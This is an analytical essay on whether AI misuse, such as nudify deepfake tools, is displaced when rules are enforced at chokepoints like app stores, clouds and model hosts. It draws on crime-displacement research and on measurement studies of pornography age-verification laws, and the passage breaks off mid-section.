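# Does AI misuse move elsewhere when rules are enforced only at platforms and clouds?

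## What are AI chokepoints and what is displacement?

Many rules on artificial intelligence apply to intermediaries: app stores, social platforms, companies that run AI models, and cloud providers that rent out computers. Each of these can be a chokepoint, meaning an intermediary that many users or suppliers must pass through, so that a rule enforced there reaches all of them. A government that wants fewer fake nudes or less AI-written fraud can order a few such companies to refuse service to offenders, and leave the companies to find those offenders among their customers. Total misuse may not fall, however, if it moves elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. They were already debating how often displacement happens decades before image generators existed.

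Sexual deepfakes, which are synthetic sexual images of real people, involve most of the relevant companies. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, general-purpose AI models made it possible in 2023 to target anyone using only one photograph and an internet connection. Some early cases came from schools.

### The layers behind one fake picture

Suppose a pupil has an ordinary photograph of a classmate and wants a nude picture of her to pass around. Eight kinds of company stand between the wish and the picture in circulation, and each could in principle refuse to take part. (If she is under 18, the result is child sexual abuse material, which the law treats more severely than a fake of an adult. The companies along the way are the same.)

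A few firms design and make the processors that large AI models need, and the United States requires sellers to get a licence before shipping the most advanced ones to China. That rule serves national strategy, but it does not stop the pupil from making the picture, because an image model can run on a home computer with a good graphics card.

Most people instead use a nudify tool, an app, website or bot that uses AI to make sexual images of a real person from an ordinary photograph. Its operator needs a cloud or hosting company to keep it online. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), surveyed 181 such sites and found that 104 used Cloudflare, a firm that delivers web pages and shields sites from attack. ISD does not suggest that Cloudflare knew this. In Britain, the Electronic Commerce Regulations of 2002 protect a web host from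 liability for a customer's illegal material if the host doesn't know about it, or acts quickly once it does. ISD wants regulators to spell out how this applies to deepfakes.

The next chokepoint is the model, the trained program that turns the photograph into the fake. Its developer can keep nudity out of the training data, train the model to refuse, or check requests and results. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now prohibits AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also prohibits systems for which such images are a foreseeable and repeatable outcome, if the provider has no reasonable and adequate measures against it.

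Operators of nudify tools typically build on someone else's general image model. They can get one from a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face or Civitai, often in a version that hobbyists have retrained on pornography. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces this supply chain for video and calls developers and model-sharing sites its critical bottlenecks, because many more modifiers and apps depend on them. Civitai has banned models that reproduce real people's likenesses. Hugging Face also has a content policy. A July letter to its chief executive, on the website of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), cited that policy and an audit that had found almost no moderation of the tools on the site.

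The pupil would probably upload the photograph to a website or app and press a button, without ever visiting a model-sharing site. The operator could refuse his request, and an app store could refuse to list the operator's app. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to supply nudification tools, and Apple and Google prohibit apps that make non-consensual nude images. But operators have little wish to comply, and regulators may be slow to make them. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*, reported in June that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the EU ban. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found nine of the ten most-visited sites still open to visitors in Germany and Italy on 2 December, the morning the ban took effect.

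Site operators often give away the first few pictures and then charge for more, at which point a card network or payment processor could refuse to serve them. Mastercard's rules for sellers of adult content, in force since 2021, require documented consent from the people depicted. ISD found sites where a familiar-looking card checkout settled in cryptocurrency through an intermediary, so a bank's usual checks may barely apply to the sale.

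He also has to find the tool, through a search engine or an advert. The UK's Online Safety Act requires search services to reduce the risk that people reach illegal content through them, and Meta prohibits adverts for nudify tools. ISD still found links to such tools on the first page of Google, Bing and Yahoo results, and adverts for them on Facebook and Instagram. ISD also asked six AI chatbots, including Grok, for a list of nudify apps, and all six declined.

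The last chokepoint is the social platform where he posts the picture. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 US law, gives platforms 48 hours to remove such an image after the victim reports it. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Targeted and Ignored* that Britain has adopted the same deadline, while the EU has no fixed one. In *Who Gets Deepfaked*, Shultz (2026) objects that takedown laws start to work only after the picture exists and somebody has found it.

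### Why governments go through intermediaries

The alternative is to go after the pupil and the site's operator, but both are hard to reach. Italy made spreading deepfakes a crime in October 2025, but Shultz notes that the police act only on the victim's own complaint, so she has to discover the picture first. The owner is hidden in the public registration records of 80 percent of the sites in ISD's survey. One of the busiest nudify businesses was registered in both England and Belize, and its terms of service specified Estonian law.

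These businesses have few suppliers, and anyone can look up the suppliers' addresses. ISD linked 104 sites to Cloudflare and found that a single registrar, Namecheap, had sold the domain names of 65. Such firms have legal departments and assets that a court can seize, and an order to one firm can affect dozens of sites whose owners no regulator has identified. Shultz and colleagues therefore propose that the EU impose due-diligence duties on app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars.

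ISD is more cautious about what a single order can achieve. Many sites depend on the same few suppliers because they use standard web software, but that software also lets an operator rebuild quickly with another supplier. ISD therefore expects lasting disruption only if several suppliers act together.

### Hosted and open-weight models

At the model layer, the ability to enforce rules depends largely on where the model runs. Users can reach a hosted model only through a provider's servers. Every request and output passes through those servers, so the provider can log the exchange, refuse it, or close the account. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The developer never receives the requests sent to these copies, so it cannot log or refuse them.

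Two image generators released in 2022 illustrate the difference. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, made users register, filtered requests and finished images, and suspended suspicious accounts. Some explicit pictures got through, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make fake nudes of particular people. Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights, a filter against sexual content, and a licence with terms of use. People who downloaded the model could switch the filter off, and the company had no practical way to enforce the licence.

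Before releasing an open-weight model, its developer can limit misuse mainly by choosing what to leave out of the training data and making the safeguards hard to remove. After release, little can be done centrally. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 judged misuse harder to prevent and trace for open-weight models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. EU law makes some allowance for this. Providers that keep control of a system, for instance by offering it through a web interface, may have to track and report misuse. For other providers, the corrective measures the law expects depend on how they released the system.

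A company that hosts an AI model can monitor how people use it, but it may not do so. Hugging Face hosts "Spaces", small tools that run a model on a server and that visitors use in a browser. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a test by the European non-profit AI Forensics in which seven of the nine most popular image-editing tools on the site undressed a woman on a plain request, which Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse to do. Those requests passed through a server, so someone could have checked them. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) found evidence of moderation in only 3 percent of the Spaces it audited. Even if Hugging Face checked every request, users could still download many of the underlying models and run them at home.

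### Displacement and its types

Displacement is misuse that continues in another place, form or time, or by other people, because a control blocked it where it was. The control must have caused the move, so if a second website was already growing before the first one closed, its later growth is not proof of displacement.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* distinguishes five forms of displacement, by whether offenders change the time, place, target, tactic or type of their offence. Writers on crime often add a sixth, a change of offender.

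| What changes | An AI example |
|---|---|
| Place | Civitai bans models of real people, and users upload them to Hugging Face |
| Time | An operator withdraws its adverts while a platform is hunting for them and runs them again a month later |
| Target | An image generator blocks the names of celebrities, and a user makes a fake of a classmate instead |
| Method | A user loses access to a nudify website and runs an open-weight model at home |
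| Offence | A user who cannot get a fake nude has a chatbot write sexual rumours about the same girl |
| Offender | A site closes under legal pressure, and a new operator takes over its customers |

The example for place is a real case, and the other five are illustrations. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users re-uploaded more than 5,000 models after Civitai, under pressure from payment processors, banned them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing would exclude the last row, because it uses "displacement" only for offenders who adapt and calls it "replacement" when new offenders take over. That distinction is sensible for a detective, but it makes no difference to the girl in the picture, so a count of total harm has to include both.

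Displaced misuse can also be milder or worse than what it replaces. The Center calls displacement benign when, for example, robbers turn to petty theft, and malign when the harm shifts to more vulnerable people, as it might in the case of the celebrity and the classmate.

The opposite effect is diffusion of benefits, in which a control reduces misuse outside the area it covers. For example, a company that adds a filter to satisfy EU law might find it simpler to switch the filter on everywhere, which would then benefit women in Brazil.

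A control's coverage is the share of misuse that passed through the controlled channel before the control began. If app stores had supplied 30 of every 100 fakes at a school, a perfect ban in the stores would not affect the other 70, unless benefits diffused. Circumvention is getting around the control to keep using the controlled channel, for example with a VPN (a service that disguises a user's location) or a false identity. A company can often see circumvention on its own systems and respond, and EU law requires providers to plan for the foreseeable kinds. Substitution is switching from the controlled channel to an uncontrolled one, where the company can't see the user. A policy's net reduction is the fall in total misuse after subtracting circumvention and substitution.

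### Two expectations

People who work on these problems tend to start from one of two hunches. The older one is that determined people always find another route. The European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN, 2022) notes that this was long the standard assumption about measures that only make a crime harder to commit, because they don't remove the motive. A burglar who steals to pay for an addiction still needs the money after one street has fitted better locks. With AI, another route is often easy to find. When Telegram removes a nudify bot, a replacement soon appears, and ISD found that bots' descriptions often include instructions for what to do after a removal. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a downloadable model may be able to fulfil next year a request that every hosted model refuses today. On this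 view, chokepoint rules inconvenience honest users and drive the others to places that nobody monitors.

A competing hunch is that small obstacles stop many people. A pupil who would use a one-click tool may not spend a weekend learning to run a model, and may lose interest in the meantime. Kamachee and colleagues argue that skilled Photoshop users could fake nudes long before 2022, but the work took time and experience, and the surge came only when new tools removed the effort. Reports involving generative AI to the main US hotline for child exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, though that count also includes other abuses, such as grooming guides. They reason that if easier tools led to the misuse, making it harder should reduce it, even if it can't be prevented completely.

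That inference is plausible but uncertain. Restricting access to the models may not reverse the effects of making them easy to use, because they are now on many private computers and their users have learned how to run them. DALL-E 2's fairly clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it may itself be a result of displacement. From August 2022, anyone who wanted fake nudes could use Stable Diffusion instead of trying to get around OpenAI's filters. The evidence for the older hunch is also incomplete, because a bot's quick return shows that its operator persisted but not how many customers followed.

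Much of the disagreement is about who the misusers are. A rule that stops nine in ten casual users but no determined ones will look like a success in a school and perhaps a failure against an organised ring. Evidence from ordinary crime doesn't support either side's hunch as the default. A 2008 review by Guerette and Bowers, summarised by the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, found displacement in 26 percent of the instances where researchers had looked for it, and diffusion of benefits in 27 percent.

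## How often does crime move when it is blocked?

*Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding by changing its setting, for example with better locks or cameras. Many evaluations covered several types of crime or several neighbouring areas, so the 102 yielded 574 observations. Two reviewers judged 26 percent of these observations consistent with displacement and 27 percent consistent with diffusion. Because these are shares of observations, the 26 percent is not the share of blocked crimes that moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing recommends using the results only as a general guide, because many of the evaluations had designs too weak to establish whether displacement or diffusion occurred.

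Only 13 of the studies had enough data to compare the amount of crime that moved with the amount that the measure prevented. Guerette and Bowers compared the two using a ratio called the weighted displacement quotient, and found that where crime did move, the amount tended to be smaller than the amount prevented. For example, a scheme might prevent 100 burglaries on one estate and cause 40 on the next.

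*Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviews 44 studies of police operations in small areas, from foot patrols to drug crackdowns. Displacement appeared in 39 percent of the studies and diffusion of benefits in 43 percent. About half the studies have no known result for diffusion, mainly because nobody looked for it, so 43 percent may be too low. More than half also had no control area (a similar place without the operation), so some of the reported effects may be ordinary ups and downs in crime.

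Sixteen studies had better data. They gave crime counts before and after the operation for the treated area, for a neighbouring "catchment" area where displaced crime might go, and for a control area. Bowers and colleagues combined them using an odds ratio:

OR = (a × d) / (b × c)

Here a and b are the numbers of crimes in the treated area before and after the operation, and c and d are the same counts for the control area. If crime falls from 100 to 80 in the treated area and stays at 100 in the control area, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio above 1 means crime fell relative to the control area. The same calculation for the catchment area gives a second ratio, and a value below 1 would suggest displacement.

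Some studies reported several results, so the team calculated the averages twice, first using the most favourable results and then the least favourable. Treated areas averaged 1.39 and 1.15, which means 28 or 13 percent less crime than expected from the control areas. Catchment areas averaged 1.14 and 1.04, or 12 and 4 percent less crime, though the 4 percent difference could easily be due to chance. On average, then, crime in the neighbouring areas either fell slightly or showed no clear change.

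That average can hide displacement if crime rises on one side of a treated area and falls on the other, because the ring around it then looks unchanged. A narrow ring also misses a dealer who moves across town. To address the distance problem, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 43 studies of larger areas, such as neighbourhoods and cities, none of which was a randomised trial. Displacement was uncommon and diffusion somewhat more common, and the 20 studies with usable figures showed no significant average effect in either direction.

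Later work mostly agrees. Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, examined 17 systematic reviews and concluded that measures aimed at particular places do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. The 17 reviews are not fully independent, since they include those by Bowers and Telep, and two others both pool trials of "hot spots" policing, which sends extra officers to the streets with the most crime. Abt and colleagues focused mainly on violence and left out reviews that dealt only with non-violent crime, which may move more easily.

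The same limit applies to a recent study from Fortaleza in Brazil, where police run surprise roadblocks called blitzes, closing a stretch of street for five or six hours and searching about 100 vehicles. In *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?*, Carvalho and Guerra (2025) analysed 3,423 blitzes from 2012 and 2013 and estimated that the average blitz cut violent crime in the immediate area by 35 percent. Crime rose by 6 percent just after the officers left, but a deterrent effect over the next two or three days offset that rise. They found no displacement to blocks within 1.5 kilometres. They also summarise a study of Dallas by Smith, Tillyer and Tregle, in which violent crime at targeted hot spots fell by 11 percent in the first year with no sign of spatial displacement.

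### The Bogotá experiment

The most serious challenge to this consensus comes from Colombia. In *Place-based interventions at scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) point out that the median study of hot spots policing has fewer than 30 hot spots per group. A study of that size can detect a large fall in crime on the treated streets but will probably miss a small rise spread over the hundreds of surrounding streets.

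In 2016 they ran a much larger trial with the city of Bogotá. They randomly assigned 1,919 street segments (stretches between two intersections) to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and rubbish collection, both, or neither. The 756 segments with extra patrols got 77 more minutes of police time a day, on top of 92. The police had crime records for all 136,984 segments in the city, so the researchers could compare streets within 250 metres of a treated street with streets further away.

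The treated streets had about 100 fewer reported crimes over the eight months, a fall that could be due to chance. On streets near the extra patrols, crime rose by an estimated 0.017 offences per street. Across about 52,000 such streets, that adds up to roughly 870 more crimes. Taking both programmes together, the best estimate is that crime in the city went up by about 800, or 2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 914 fewer crimes to 1,926 more, so the true effect could be zero or a modest fall. Blattman and colleagues are more confident that crime in the city did not fall by more than 2 or 3 percent.

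The estimates are 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent crimes, including about 60 fewer homicides and sexual assaults. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them is significant, though only at the lenient 10 percent level.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this estimate. The estimated spillover is about nine times the number of crimes prevented on the treated streets, which is more than displacement alone could produce. Unless offenders who moved also began committing many more crimes, much of the 900 must be noise or have some other cause. The result also depends on the model of proximity, since the rise disappeared when the researchers counted how many treated streets were nearby instead of only checking whether there was one. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024), which uses the Bogotá data to test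 a new statistical method, reports the original displacement of property crime as only marginally significant.

Even so, the Bogotá study weakens the case for optimism. Nearly all of the studies that the reviews pooled would have missed an effect of 0.017 crimes per street, and Blattman and colleagues think that this older evidence is still compatible with large harmful spillovers. Findings of "no significant displacement" may partly reflect studies that were too small to detect any.

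### Why some crimes move more easily

Blattman and colleagues explain the split by motive. A thief who sees a patrol car still wants money, and he can steal on the next street instead. But if an officer's presence prevents a drunken fight outside a bar, the two men probably won't fight somewhere else. An earlier version of the paper distinguishes crimes with a "more sustained motive" from crimes of passion. Their categories match this distinction fairly well, because they class violent robbery as a property crime.

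The paper offers this as one interpretation, and other research gives it some support. It cites research by Dell on Mexico, where drug trafficking, a crime with a very sustained motive, moved to neighbouring municipalities when enforcement increased. It also cites an experiment in India in which drunk drivers took other roads to avoid police checkpoints. These drivers had no long-term criminal purpose and only wanted to get home, but that motive lasted long enough for them to take a detour of a few minutes. Whether a crime moves therefore seems to depend on how long the motive lasts compared with how long the detour takes.

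### Motorcycle thieves without helmets

If that is right, a small obstacle should stop people whose motive is brief. West Germany's helmet law tested this by accident. The law made helmets compulsory on larger motorcycles in 1976 and on smaller ones in 1978, but there was no penalty until on-the-spot fines began in August 1980. Mayhew, Clarke and Elliott (1989), in *Motorcycle Theft, Helmet Legislation and Displacement*, found that the law had no effect on thefts until the fines began. The theft rate then fell steadily, and by 1986 it was below 40 percent of its 1980 level. Someone who steals a motorcycle on impulse rarely has a helmet with him, and once police were fining riders without helmets, he would soon attract their attention.

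Mayhew and colleagues then checked whether motorcycle thieves had switched to other crimes. They reasoned that displacement is likely only if another crime serves the same purpose without much more risk or effort. A broker who can no longer profit from insider trading might try another fraud, but is unlikely to start mugging people. For a youth who wants a thrill or a ride home, the nearest substitutes for a motorcycle are a car and a bicycle. West Germany had about 100,000 fewer motorcycle thefts in 1986 than in 1980. Car thefts rose by only 6,000, much as they had in the years before the fines. Bicycle thefts jumped at first and then dropped, ending more than 50,000 below their 1980 level, although changes in insurance and better locks may explain some of the drop.

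All other theft rose by 21 percent over the same years, or about 400,000 offences. Mayhew and colleagues use this to show that thieves in general had not become less active. Some of the rise could have come from would-be motorcycle thieves switching to other kinds of theft. That seems unlikely for joyriders, since a theft such as shoplifting wouldn't give them anything to ride, but national totals can't rule it out.

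The drop in motorcycle theft itself is harder to dismiss, because it happened elsewhere too. In London, thefts fell from 5,280 to 3,997 in the year after Britain's 1973 helmet law. Dutch surveys showed a fall after a similar law in 1975, and *Role of Helmet Laws in Preventing Motorcycle Theft in Madras, India* (Natarajan and Clarke, 1994) reported another fall.

The helmet requirement did not stop every thief. Mayhew and colleagues list four reasons for stealing a motorcycle: to sell it, to keep it, to joyride, and to get somewhere. They assume that people who steal a motorcycle to sell or keep it plan ahead and would bring a helmet. Because thefts fell by more than 60 percent, they infer, without having interviewed any thieves, that perhaps most of the thefts had been unplanned.

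Even a very strong motive can be brief. Mayhew and colleagues note that suicides in Britain fell substantially after household gas stopped being poisonous, although other methods remained available.

### What carries over to AI misuse

Nearly all of this research studies movement from one street to another, and most of the ways the internet differs from a street make displacement easier. A burglar who leaves his usual area has to travel and find out which houses are empty, whereas a pupil who finds a nudify site closed can find another through a search engine in about a minute. That delay may not stop even someone acting on impulse. The near-zero average for catchment areas therefore poorly predicts what happens when one website or app disappears.

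The burglary studies have no real counterpart to the sellers of AI misuse tools, which is probably the best reason to doubt that their results apply here. Nudify operators advertise, and some prepare their users for the next removal. An operator earns money from each customer who follows him, so his motive is as lasting as a drug trafficker's, and he can rebuild quickly. His persistence can keep customers who would otherwise give up.

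Predictability may also matter. Carvalho and Guerra suspect that the Fortaleza blitzes displaced little crime because nobody could tell where the next one would be. A platform's filter, by contrast, is always running, and an operator whose advert is rejected can keep submitting new ones.

Some obstacles remain online, and they are more like the need for a helmet than like a police patrol. Running an image model at home takes a suitable computer and some patience with unfamiliar software. A customer may not trust an unknown site with his card details or with the knowledge of what he asked for, and a 14-year-old may have no card. Someone who made a fake only because an advert gave him the idea may not think of it again once the adverts stop. A determined person would soon get past any of these obstacles, just as he would soon get hold of a helmet. We would have to measure how many people each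 one stops, because we can't infer it from street crime.

The pupil who makes a fake on a dare is like the joyrider, and small obstacles should work best on him. A man who, in a fit of rage, asks a chatbot for help with a threatening message is like the fighters outside the bar. A refusal may give him time to calm down, unless he can immediately switch to another chatbot.

Someone fixated on a former partner may be no more skilled than the pupil, but his purpose can last for months and concerns one particular woman. Like the thief who wants a motorcycle to keep and will find a helmet first, he will probably look for another tool if the easy ones are blocked. Blocking them may delay him or make him leave more traces without ending the threat to her.

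Fraud gangs and nudify operators want money, like thieves who steal to resell. They can compare suppliers, and a block raises their costs without removing their motive. Firms that buy restricted chips through middlemen have, if anything, a stronger and longer-lasting motive, and ordinary street crime is a weak guide to their behaviour.

Each group's share of users differs from its share of the harm. Joyriders may be the majority of users, while a few dozen operators supply the tools for most of the pictures. A control that stops many pupils but no operators could still achieve a large net reduction in misuse, as long as the operators do not replace those pupils with new ones.

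The German helmet law applied on every road in the country, and few AI rules have that kind of reach. Steering-column locks are a closer comparison to most AI rules. Britain introduced them on new vehicles in 1971, and Mayhew and colleagues recall that thefts of older, unprotected vehicles then rose. Thieves could find a car without the lock that suited them just as well. A ban in one app store, or by one AI company, similarly leaves many alternatives that the ban doesn't cover.

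For its first four years, the helmet law carried no penalties and had no visible effect on theft, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that thieves had found a way round it. Similarly, if nudify sites keep their European visitors while regulators still lack the power to act, we can infer little about displacement, because nothing has yet blocked the misuse.

Where rules are actually enforced, the reasoning of Mayhew and colleagues suggests that misuse is most likely to move to other nudify sites and bots, where the pupil can get the same picture with the same effort. General image tools with weak filters are the next most likely, followed by models that he would have to install and run himself. Photoshop should be among the least likely.

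## How is displacement measured?

To find out whether misuse really moves in that order, an evaluator needs counts like those in the policing studies, for a treated area, a likely destination and a control area. Guerette and Bowers combined such counts using the weighted displacement quotient, which Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, had devised with burglary schemes in mind:

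WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

A is the number of crimes in the treated area, B the number in the likely destination, and C the number in the control area. Counts marked 0 are from before the measure, and those marked 1 are from after it. Dividing by C removes any trend that all three areas share. The bottom of the fraction is negative if crime in the treated area fell relative to the control area, and the top is positive if crime in the destination rose by the same comparison.

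Suppose crime falls from 1,000 to 600 in the treated area and rises from 500 to 600 at the destination, while the control area stays at 2,000. The top half is 600/2,000 − 500/2,000 = 0.05, and the bottom half is 600/2,000 − 1,000/2,000 = −0.2. The quotient is −0.25, so for every four fewer crimes in the treated area, there was one more at the destination. If the control area had instead grown from 2,000 to 2,400, the destination's rise would only have matched the general trend, and the quotient would be 0.

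Ratcliffe and Breen (2011), in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*, give the same formula and reproduce Bowers and Johnson's guide to its values:

| Quotient | What happened at the destination |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Crime fell by more than in the treated area |
| Between 0 and 1 | Crime fell, but by less than in the treated area |
| 0 | No displacement or diffusion |
| Between −1 and 0 | Crime rose, but by less than the measure prevented |
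| −1 | The rise cancelled out the crime prevented |
| Below −1 | The rise was larger than the crime prevented |

The guide works only if crime in the treated area fell relative to the control area. Bowers and Johnson insist on this condition because a measure that prevented no crime could not have displaced any. Ratcliffe and Breen's results from seven weeks of extra police patrols in Camden, New Jersey, show how misleading the quotient is otherwise. During the patrols, violent crime in the treated area rose very slightly more than in the rest of the city, so the denominator was about 0.001 and the quotient was −109. By the guide, that would mean extreme displacement, even though violent crime at the destination fell by 54 percent. For vehicle crime the quotient was 2.3, which Ratcliffe and Breen interpret as a large diffusion of benefits. But the numerator and denominator were both positive,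 meaning that the treated area and the destination had each done worse than the rest of the city.

It is safer to estimate the number of crimes prevented. Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* includes a formula for this "total net effect":

TNE = [A0 × (C1/C0) − A1] + [B0 × (C1/C0) − B1]

Each bracket is the number of crimes predicted from the control area's trend minus the number that occurred. In the first example above, that is 400 − 100 = 300 crimes prevented. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also works through a real project, in which crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the treated area and from 178 to 157 at the destination, but rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The total net effect was about 131 crimes prevented. The Center reports a quotient of 0.411, but its counts give 0.26.

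All of these measures are unreliable when there are few cases. Suppose a school bans phones to stop deepfakes, and this school, its neighbour and a comparison school for each have about five cases a year. If the cases occur independently, the standard error of the combined change is about six cases, so even preventing all five at the school with the ban would not be distinguishable from chance. Counts of online misuse usually vary more than this, because one person can post hundreds of pictures in an evening.

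### Age checks on pornography sites

Some of the best measurements of online displacement come from laws unrelated to AI. Since 2023, 25 US states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults, for instance by checking ID. Pornhub, the largest such site, responded by blocking everyone in nearly all of those states. Its main rivals, XVideos and XNXX, which share a Czech owner, ignored the laws and stayed open. Someone in Texas could therefore switch to a rival, or reach Pornhub by using a VPN to appear to be in another state.

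Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, analysed browsing records from about 550,000 computers and phones whose owners had let the measurement company Comscore install tracking software. Comscore knew roughly where each owner lived, so visits made through a VPN were still recorded and counted in the owner's home state. The records run from 2022 to 2024, and the estimates cover the 15 states with at least two months of data after restrictions began.

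The method, difference-in-differences, compares changes in states with and without a new law. If weekly viewing falls by ten minutes in a state with the law and by two minutes in states without it, the law's estimated effect is an eight-minute drop. Because the states' restrictions began at different times, Brown and colleagues built a separate comparison for each state, covering the 16 weeks before its block and the eight weeks after. They compared each state only with states that had no block during those weeks, then pooled the results. This approach avoids a known bias in simpler versions of the method, which can use states already under a block as the baseline for states that start later.

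In the second month, time on Pornhub was down 54 percent, while time on XVideos and XNXX went up. Across all adult sites, including more than 200,000 smaller ones, viewing fell 8 percent. The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 11 percent.

To find out what had happened to the rest, Brown and colleagues sorted the 25 most-used sites by whether they had restricted access. Devices had spent an average of 4.68 minutes a week on those sites. The average is low because two-thirds of the devices never visited an adult site.

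| What happened to the time | Minutes a week | Hours in every 100 (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that never complied | 2.29 | 50 |
| It stayed on compliant sites, probably through VPNs | 1.41 | 30 |
| It moved from compliant to noncompliant sites | 0.49 | 10 |
| It ended | 0.49 | 10 |

The VPN figure is the least certain, because the records don't show who was using one. Brown and colleagues counted all remaining time on compliant sites as circumvention. Their figures imply that about 0.64 minutes of it was on Pornhub and 0.77 minutes was on smaller compliant sites, some of which adults could use lawfully by passing an age check. The researchers expect this lawful use to be unimportant because Pornhub dominated the compliant group, but Pornhub had only 59 percent of that group's time. They also classified sites partly by testing them in May 2026, so a site that was still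 open in 2024 could have been counted as compliant. The true VPN figure may therefore be well under 30 hours. That wouldn't change the estimate of how much viewing ended.

The panel also contains no minors, the people the laws aim to protect. The indirect evidence on teenagers is contradictory. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because they used VPNs more, but desktop viewing fell more in households with children than in households without. The software didn't record private browsing windows, and 87 percent of the devices were desktop computers, although Pornhub reports that about 92 percent of its US visits come from mobile devices. Total viewing didn't fall by more than 15 percent in any of the groups that Brown and colleagues examined.

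### Calculating the net reduction

The same accounting works for any chokepoint, and a short formula combines coverage, circumvention and substitution:

net reduction = coverage × (1 − circumvention rate) × (1 − substitution rate)

Each rate is a share of what remained after the previous step. For the adult sites, coverage was 0.5, or 50 of every 100 hours. Of those 50 hours, 30 continued, so the circumvention rate was 0.6. Of the 20 hours that the restrictions blocked, 10 moved to other sites, so the substitution rate was 0.5. The net reduction is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10 hours in every 100.

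Multiplying the three terms shows what limits a policy. If nobody could use a VPN and half of the blocked time still moved elsewhere, the net reduction would be 25 hours. If the laws had reached 90 hours in every 100, with the other rates unchanged, it would be 18. Neither forecast is quite realistic. People who use a VPN are probably more motivated than average, so more than half of their viewing might move if the VPNs stopped working. And if the laws reached more viewing, fewer sites would remain open, so the substitution rate should fall. Brown and colleagues discuss a proposal to have phones and computers confirm the user's age, which would make VPNs less useful but leave the noncompliant sites open.

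Coverage limits how large the net reduction can be. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) argues that circumvention limits it too, because VPNs will remain available and no age check can stop an adult from setting up a device and giving it to a child.

The formula assumes that each hour of misuse that moves elsewhere remains one hour. A nudify operator who moves to a new site and finds a bigger audience could push the substitution rate above 1, making the net reduction negative. Diffusion of benefits would have to be added separately.

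The weighted displacement quotient for the same data is −0.5. Time on compliant sites, the treated area, fell from 50 hours to 30, and time at the destination rose from 50 to 60. With a flat control series, the quotient is 10 divided by −20, which is the substitution rate with a minus sign. If nobody had used a VPN, time on compliant sites would have fallen from 50 hours to 0, and half of it would have moved to the destination, raising time there from 50 to 75. The quotient would still be −0.5, although the net reduction would be 25 hours instead of 10. An evaluator who reported only the quotient would therefore miss circumvention. The total net effect is correct in both cases, but it doesn't show whether a disappointing result came from low coverage, VPNs or rival sites.

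### Why search figures don't subtract

Most researchers can't get records like Comscore's. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) studied the same laws using Google Trends, a free service that shows how popular a search term is over time. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51 percent, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1 percent and searches for VPNs by 23.6 percent.

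Google Trends puts each search term on its own scale, on which 100 is that term's busiest week. The 51 percent fall for Pornhub and the 48 percent rise for XVideos are therefore percentages of different totals, and they don't show that almost everybody moved. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), Pornhub had about three times as many searches as XVideos. If Pornhub starts with 300 searches and XVideos with 100, Pornhub loses 153 and XVideos gains 48, so the total falls by about a quarter. Lang and colleagues made a similar rough adjustment and found a net fall about two-thirds as large as Pornhub's loss.

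Even the adjusted figure does not measure the net reduction in viewing. The two sites have only about 40 percent of the market. Someone can search for a VPN once and use it for a year, and a regular visitor to Pornhub may have bookmarked the site and never search for it. Google also infers a searcher's location from their IP address, so it counts a Texan using a VPN server in New Jersey as being in New Jersey, which makes the decline in Texas look larger than it was.

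Searches correlated with worldwide visits from 2020 to 2025 at 0.84 for Pornhub and 0.81 for XVideos. Searches and visits therefore tend to move together, but a 51 percent fall in searches may not mean a 51 percent fall in visits, especially after a law has changed how people reach a site. Compliant companies reported traffic losses of 80 percent or more. The search data are good evidence of the direction of the change, and Brown and colleagues found the same direction. So did a study they summarise, by Agarwal and colleagues, which used website traffic from five states with laws and ten without.

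### Synthetic control and placebo tests

All of these studies depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the law. A single neighbouring state may be a poor guide, because it may have been on a different path already. Lang and colleagues used a synthetic control, which is a weighted mix of unaffected groups that estimates what would have happened without the intervention. Their 2025 paper works through the case of Louisiana, whose law took effect on 1 January 2023:

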